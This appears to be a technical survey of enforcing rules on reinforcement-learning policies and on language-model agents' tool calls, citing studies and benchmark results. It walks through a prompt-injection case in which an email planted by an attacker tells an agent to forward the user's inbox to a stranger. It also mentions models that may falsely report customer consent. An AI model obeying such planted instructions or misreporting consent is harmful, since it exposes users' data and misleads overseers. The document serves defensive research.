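A scenario can also behave differently as a cost than as a veto. In the published code for the first rule, a left turn blocks right turns until the robot moves forward. A veto would prevent the right turn, but during training the robot can still make it. The code then blocks left turns too, so every further turn counts as a violation until the robot moves forward. Before reusing a veto as a cost, it helps to check what the rule does after a violation.

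*Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario-Based Programming* (Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, compares the budget with fixed penalties. A penalty of 0.1 gave good task performance but many violations, while a penalty of 1.0 gave few violations but poor task performance. The budget method matched the better of the two results on each measure.

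### Learning the rule from labeled examples

Sometimes an engineer can recognize a bad decision but can't easily write a rule for it. Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, proposed a method for this:

1. People label recorded pairs of a state and an action as good or bad.
2. Software fits a decision tree to the labels. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about features that the engineers choose, such as the average of recent measurements.
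3. The engineers read the tree and correct it if necessary.
4. They train the policy again. When the tree flags an action, the program multiplies a positive reward by a number m between 0 and 1, or divides a negative reward by m.

They tested it on three systems:

| System | Bad behavior | Labeled pairs, bad and good | Reduction in bad behavior | Effect on reward | Added training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
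| Aurora | Lowers its rate on a nearly perfect network | 11,000 and 11,000 | about 60% | none or higher | up to 38% |
| Traffic lights | Gives green to empty lanes while others are jammed | 14,000 and 82,000 | 89.4% | higher | about 11% per episode |
| Snake | Turns away from an apple with no obstacle nearby | 3,500 and 18,000 | 93% | about 1.5% lower | about 1% |

Carmel and Katz attribute the small loss in Snake to harsh penalties. Moving away from the apple normally loses 1 point, but with m = 0.1 a flagged move loses 10, a tenth of the penalty for dying. Multiplying rewards also fails to penalize a flagged action that earns 0, and a flagged action with a positive reward still earns something.

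These experiments don't fully test the method's main purpose, because the researchers could already describe the bad behavior. For Aurora, they picked out bad pairs by low delay and a ratio of sent to received data below 1.2 in all ten recent measurements. The tree then found cutoffs of 1.195 and 1.2. It can evidently recover a rule from examples, but labels from people who disagree or can't explain their choices would be less consistent.

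*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) presents a newer method that trains a policy on recordings with no unsafe states. Instead of labels, the method uses a plain-language description of the safety rule to identify which states are unsafe.

### Averages and guarantees

A limit on expected cost constrains only the average across episodes. A robot that breaks a rule once in every second episode averages 0.5 violations per episode, and so does one that breaks it 100 times in one episode out of 200. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) criticizes such limits because they can hide rare catastrophic failures. Setting the limit to zero doesn't solve the problem, since that would require a policy with no violations, which Corsi and colleagues consider "almost impossible" to achieve.

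A good reward doesn't show that the policy has learned the rule either. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tested an agent that moved on slippery ground and lost a point for sliding into lava. The agent earned a reasonable reward but kept sliding into lava throughout training, while shielded agents rarely did.

Engineers can still get a guarantee for an individual network by verifying it, as with the 38 Turtlebot networks that provably never turn back and forth. This works for networks with two layers of 32 neurons, but even at that size many checks didn't finish within 36 hours and 6 GB of memory.

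A budget fits better when occasional violations are acceptable. *ProSh* (2025) gives a small example where the best policy stays within an average cost of 0.5, even though one of its possible paths exceeds that. A classic shield would block the action this policy needs.

### New states and new rules

A policy trained on costs may not follow the rules in situations it didn't encounter in training. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight training algorithms of this kind on simulated diabetes patients. Policies that did well on the patients they had trained with often broke safety margins on new ones. The paper also studied a runtime shield as a remedy. A veto still checks its condition in a new state, if the sensors and any model it uses are correct, but the policy may do its task badly there.

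Adding a rule later is also harder with a training cost than with a veto, which can take effect immediately. The policy needs more training, and if the penalties are fixed, the engineers may have to adjust the old ones too. The main practical advantage of multipliers is that training adjusts them automatically, but the Turtlebot experiments used at most three rules. Corsi and colleagues also expect difficulties when rules conflict, when rules change during training, or when the policy breaks them so rarely that it gets little feedback.

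Conflicts between rules are less dangerous when the rules are costs, however. Suppose the Turtlebot has made all the left turns it is allowed and now faces a wall. The second rule forbids another left turn and the first forbids a right turn, so if both were vetoes, the robot could only go forward. With costs, it can turn away and accept a small penalty.

### What a reader can learn from the rule

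Yerushalmi and colleagues suggest that scenarios can help document an agent's behavior. The scenarios show what the engineers wanted, but only tests or verification can establish whether the network does it. With a veto, the code that people read also runs when the agent acts, and engineers can log which rule blocked which action.

Short rules can contain mistakes too. The published scenario for Aurora starts blocking one increase later than its description says. Decision trees are harder to read, and how hard depends on the features used to build them. The tree for the traffic lights was ten levels deep, so Carmel and Katz began with the top three levels. When they built the tree from the features meant for Snake, it was twenty levels deep.

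### Keeping the veto as a backstop

Engineers can train a policy on the cost and still run it with the veto. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this, using a cost multiplier during training and a shield during deployment. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that even a policy trained under a shield doesn't have the shield's guarantee on its own, so the shield has to stay on after training.

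*Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of a veto and a penalty. In its simulation, a warehouse robot fetches and delivers boxes while avoiding a forklift. People wrote a behavior tree with conditions such as "has the item" and "safe from the forklift". Software learned to estimate which actions would undo a condition the robot had already met, and the veto blocked those actions. The penalty lowered the reward whenever the robot undid such a condition. Each version ran for 1,000 episodes.

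| Training | Veto in use | Success | Timeouts | Episodes in which the robot lost the box | Episodes that broke the forklift condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | no | 78% | 3% | 54.6% | 37.7% |
| No rule | added | 44% | 31% | 0.2% | 34.4% |
| Penalty | no | 83% | 1% | 13.8% | 43.5% |
| Penalty | added | 82% | 1% | 1.1% | 27.3% |
| Under the veto | yes | 93% | 0% | 0% | 19.3% |

Adding the veto to the policies trained without a rule cut their success rate almost in half. Rietz and colleagues explain that a policy might have learned to finish by dropping the box from too high, then got stuck when the veto prevented this. The penalized policies had mostly stopped losing the box, so the veto barely lowered their success rate and removed most of the remaining cases. Training under the veto still worked best. The forklift results show the limits of a learned veto, since even the best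 version broke that condition in almost a fifth of episodes.

Training with a penalty doesn't always prepare a policy for a veto. In Wu and colleagues' attacking game, even robots trained with a fixed penalty won fewer games once a filter was added. One possible reason is that the penalty and the filter act at different times. A robot that drops a box gets the penalty on the same step the veto would block, but a filter has to correct a running robot well before the fall that brings the penalty. Penalizing the filter's interventions instead of the falls might reduce this mismatch.

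In BPpy, a scenario can carry rewards and penalties, as in the pancake program by Yaacov and colleagues, and still block events. An engineer could enforce the Turtlebot's turning rules only through penalties, so that they never trap the robot against a wall, and keep a veto on driving into one.

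## Rules on the tool calls of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that can call tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading email, editing files or making payments. A surrounding program, the runtime, gives the model the user's request. When the model replies with a tool call, such as `transfer(to="Bob", amount=100)`, the runtime executes it and adds the result to the model's input.

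Here the language model is the policy, and each tool call counts as one action, even though the model writes it token by token. The rule layer is a program that checks each proposed call before the runtime executes it.

### One call from proposal to refusal

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list emailed by Alice. To do so, the agent must summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. In one of those emails, an attacker has planted an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

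| Step | Proposed call | Rule that applies | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search for Alice's email | allows this sender and subject | the to-do list |
| 2 | look up the user's Slack name | allows it | "alice" |
| 3 | read the last 20 emails | allows exactly 20 | the emails, including the planted instruction |
| 4 | email the inbox to the stranger | none | a refusal |
| 5 | send the summary to "alice" on Slack | allows this recipient | confirmation |

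At step 4, the checker blocks the call because no rule allows sending email. Instead of the tool's result, the model receives a message that explains why, suggests other tools or arguments, and repeats the user's original request. The model then proposes the Slack message, which the checker allows.

### How the rules are written and combined

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, write each rule as a trigger, a list of conditions and an enforcement. This rule asks the user to confirm any transfer outside the family:

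```
rule @confirm_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

A rule's trigger can be a proposed action, a change of state or the end of the task. If all the rule's conditions hold, the program can stop the agent, ask the user, execute a preset action or have the model reconsider. The rule resembles Katz's triple of input condition, output condition and action, but its conditions can also cover earlier steps.

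AgentSpec allows any action that no rule applies to. If several rules apply, the program enforces all of them, but the language's definition doesn't specify in what order. If one rule requires asking the user about a transfer and another requires stopping the agent, the order may determine whether the user is asked.

Progent blocks every tool call that no rule allows. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, and includes a fallback, which can be to end the run, ask the user or return a message. The checker goes through the forbid rules first and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If one rule allows transfers to family and another forbids transfers above $1,000, the checker blocks a $2,000 transfer to a family member, regardless of the order of the rules in the file.

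Organizations can stack Progent rule sets by priority, and a lower set decides only if no rule in the higher set applies. For example, if the higher set allows transfers to family and only the lower set limits transfers to $1,000, a $2,000 transfer to family goes through. Behavioral programming would block this transfer, because a block there outweighs any number of requests. *Agentao* (2026) also layers its rules, but runs hard safety checks before the ordinary rules.

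A language model writes Progent's first rule set from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of calls that rule set P allows. The solver Z3 tests whether a new set P′ satisfies

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A change that only removes permissions takes effect automatically, while any other change needs approval. In the example, adding the Slack tool after step 1 needs approval, but restricting its recipient to "alice" after step 2 does not. In tests, 6% of changes needed approval.

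Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, use permits, requirements and forbids, written in the programming language and proof checker Lean. The checker allows a call c exactly when

(p₁(c) or … or pₖ(c)) and (r₁(c) and … and rₘ(c)) and not (f₁(c) or … or fₙ(c)),

where the p are permits, the r requirements and the f forbids, and when no rule hits an error, such as missing data. This works much like the set of enabled events in behavioral programming, with permits as requests, and forbids and unmet requirements as blocks. The order of the rules therefore makes no difference. Rules can also refer to the past, for example to require that the agent has read an order before it changes it. Sankar and colleagues proved that the checker's decision matches the formal meaning of the rules for every possible history.

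Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, write rules that describe whole sequences of tool calls. The expression `read_inbox . send_email` lets the agent send an email only after it has read the inbox. Conditions can refer to earlier results. For example, a rule can limit a payment to the amount on an invoice the agent has read.

### Harm prevented and tasks completed

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot controlled by a language model. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category, such as those that would break objects. With rules, it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. They also gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions. It tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. Of the other 89, 58 came from two categories where the agent hadn't written the flaw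 the instruction asked for. The researchers based the rules on the test set's descriptions of the risks, so these results don't show how well such rules handle risks nobody described.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in emails, files and web pages. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) reran Progent on the banking tasks with a smaller model, gemma-4-26B. The share of successful attacks fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. All the remaining successful attacks involved requests such as paying a bill "like last month", which don't name the recipient's account, so rules derived from the request couldn't restrict which account was paid.

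Other researchers used τ²-bench, in which simulated customers ask a company's agent to change bookings, orders or phone contracts. The agent receives the company's rules as text. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) presents four hand-written checks for the airline, while Yu and colleagues had a language model turn the company's text into rules.

| Study | Company | Model | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
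|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | airline | GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | airline | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | airline | gemma-4-26B | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | airline | Llama-3.3-70B | 22.8% | 46.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | retailer | gemma-4-26B | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Sankar and colleagues | airline, retailer, telecom | five Qwen models | 72.7% | 70.9% |

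Checks can raise success on the airline tasks because the airline's tools execute any well-formed call, even one the company forbids, whereas the retailer's tools already reject many such calls. The benchmark scores the final state of the database, so a forbidden cancellation makes the agent fail the task. In the GPT-4o mini test, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on tasks where a check intervened. On the other tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance.

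Agents may have scored higher with checks without recovering from refusals and finishing the job. The Llama agent with checks succeeded in 117 of 250 runs but executed only 28 calls that could change the database. At least 89 of its successes therefore involved no such call, so the right outcome in those runs was to leave the bookings unchanged.

Yu and colleagues also counted violations, using separate handwritten rules. With gemma-4-26B, their checks reduced the share of database-changing calls that broke a rule from 66.3% to 2.6% at the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% at the retailer. Most of the calls the checks refused lacked the customer's confirmation. If one "yes" is counted as confirming several announced changes, the rates without checks are 36.8% and 13.6%. Task scores miss many of these violations, since 52 of the 239 successful retail runs without checks contained at least one.

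In Sankar and colleagues' tests, the rules blocked about 21% of proposed calls. When agents ran without checks, they made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of 1,390 runs, so most of the blocked calls would probably have done no lasting damage. In a separate test with planted and openly harmful instructions, the rules let agents read data but not change it. These rules cut the success rate of openly harmful instructions from 57.9% to 5.9%, but they also cut success on ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%.

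### Rules that block too much

Yu and colleagues' language model turned an instruction to authenticate customers first into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. This included the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never use any tool. Their compiler repairs such a rule by removing from its set of blocked tools any that can satisfy its condition. It checks each rule separately, so two rules can still deadlock if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other.

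Another rule was supposed to make the agent check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiled version blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. The researchers found the mistake by replaying the rule on recordings of runs made without checks. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

Handwritten rules need the same scrutiny. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a deterministic rule can still give the wrong answer. Reddy and colleagues compared their rules' refusals with the benchmark's correct solutions. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it refused a call, but the baggage check was right only 2 times out of 42.

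### What differs from robots and games

Unlike an action in DeepRM, a tool call can contain any text, so the checker has no complete list of alternatives from which to pick the next-highest score. It could hide forbidden tools from the model, like a mask, but it can't list every email the model shouldn't send. Most of these systems therefore ask the model for another proposal. This resembles the Turtlebot's repeated draws, except that the model also receives the reason for the refusal and can change its plan.

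The checker could also look for a similar call that the rules allow, as projection does for a motor's thrust. Suppose an account has spent 60 of its 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend another 70. The nearest allowed amount is 40, but a smaller payment may be useless to the customer. Sankar and colleagues therefore search only among edits that someone has defined as preserving the user's intent. They ran this search on 252 recorded refusals caused by a call's arguments and found an allowed edit for 88, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Most of these edits sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the edits, so the effect on task success is unknown.

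The state that these rules depend on is also harder to observe than a robot's distance from a wall. A program can look up a booking in a database, but a customer's consent may exist only in the conversation, and the model may wrongly report that the customer agreed. Yu and colleagues' checker therefore takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. Sankar and colleagues tie each confirmation to one exact call and let the agent use it only once. In their tests, another model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

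Different tool calls can have the same effect, so a rule against a file-deletion tool doesn't cover a Python program that deletes the same file. Tiffany and colleagues point out that the arguments of a call such as `send_money(recipient, amount)` show its effect, while a checker would have to analyze the whole program in a call to `run_python(source)`. They switched off the general Python tool in their longer tests. Rules on tool calls apply only to calls that go through the checker, so they don't cover harmful advice in the agent's written answers.

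### What agents do after a refusal

Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm. They tested both on the same 278 tasks with five models.

| Measure | Bare refusal | Refusal with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
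| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Explanations reduced pointless repetition and helped agents meet the missing requirement. One agent requested payment of a bill that wasn't overdue, then switched to the customer's overdue bill after the refusal. The difference in completed tasks could be due to chance. Some of the refused actions should never happen, so the low recovery rates don't mean that agents failed in every other case.

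Whether an agent recovers from a refused tool call depends on whether it has another way to do the task. In Tiffany and colleagues' tests on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and programming tasks with over 600 tools, the agent resolved 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo's shorter tasks, the agent made an allowed call after only 17 of 54 refusals, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Most of those refusals blocked the action the user had asked for, such as changing a scheduled payment, so the agent repeated the call or gave up.

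A language model gets a new input after each refusal, because the refusal stays in its history, unlike the robot turning back and forth at the crate. It can still get stuck, as in one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, where the agent kept triggering the same check and failed all five runs. The rule layer can also cause the loop. *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance* (2026) describes a supervisor that counts the errors caused by its own blocks as reasons to block again. Making the supervisor less strict after such errors reduced the blocking and could restore task success.

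Models also differ in how they respond to a tool's refusal. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a search tool returned a refusal when its documents didn't contain the answer to a question. With these refusals, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 83.7% of the time, up from 24.4%. For Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. The refusals reported missing information and didn't forbid an action, so the same models may respond differently to a blocked payment.

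Agent software often retries failed calls automatically. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) mentions a plugin for Google's Agent Development Kit that retries up to three times. Retrying is useful after a temporary network fault, but a call refused by a rule will fail again unless something relevant has changed, such as the customer giving consent.

Each refusal also takes time, because the model has to make another proposal. This added 7 to 11 seconds on Toolathlon, whereas Tiffany and colleagues' ordinary rule checks took less than a millisecond. The largest delay in their system came from having a language model write new rules for each task, which took 148 seconds on average. A Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with their system and 548 without it. A company can avoid most of this delay by writing its rules once and reusing them.

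### Training a model for its runtime

A model can also learn in advance what its runtime allows, much as a robot can train with its filter on. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Policy Distillation*, did this with the language model Qwen3-8B and a runtime called Pi. Besides executing tool calls, the runtime tracks which work is still due and whether the agent may finish. Their method has three steps:

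1. A program replays recorded solutions through the runtime. Before each decision, it writes a short document that lists what is done, what is still due and whether the agent may give its final answer.
2. The original model receives this document and proposes several actions. The program keeps one that the runtime accepts and that matches the recorded decision, tool and arguments.
3. Training teaches the model to choose this action with the document, to choose it without the document, and to write the document itself from the ordinary input.

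Suppose the runtime requires the call `lookup(item_id=42)` before a final answer. The first document lists the lookup as pending and the final answer as blocked. After the call, the next document lists the lookup as complete and the final answer as allowed. The model no longer receives these documents once it is in use.

Zhu and colleagues tested the result on 583 new tasks. "Compliance" is their score for following the runtime's rules.

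| Training | Tasks completed | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 19.9% |
| Imitating recorded actions | 2.1% | 55.9% |
| Learning from a teacher model on the learner's own attempts | 15.6% | 66.2% |
| New method, actions without documents only | 20.6% | 43.7% |
| New method, complete | 23.0% | 49.2% |

Most of the gain in completed tasks came from training on actions that the runtime had accepted. Learning about the documents added 2.4 percentage points, but it may matter more on unfamiliar tasks. On 92 tasks from another benchmark, the complete method solved 20, while the original model and the version trained on actions alone each solved 12.

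The trained model still scored below 50% on compliance, so the runtime has to keep enforcing its rules. The model would also need new training for a different runtime. The replayed histories follow recorded solutions, so the model probably gets little practice at recovering from a refusal.
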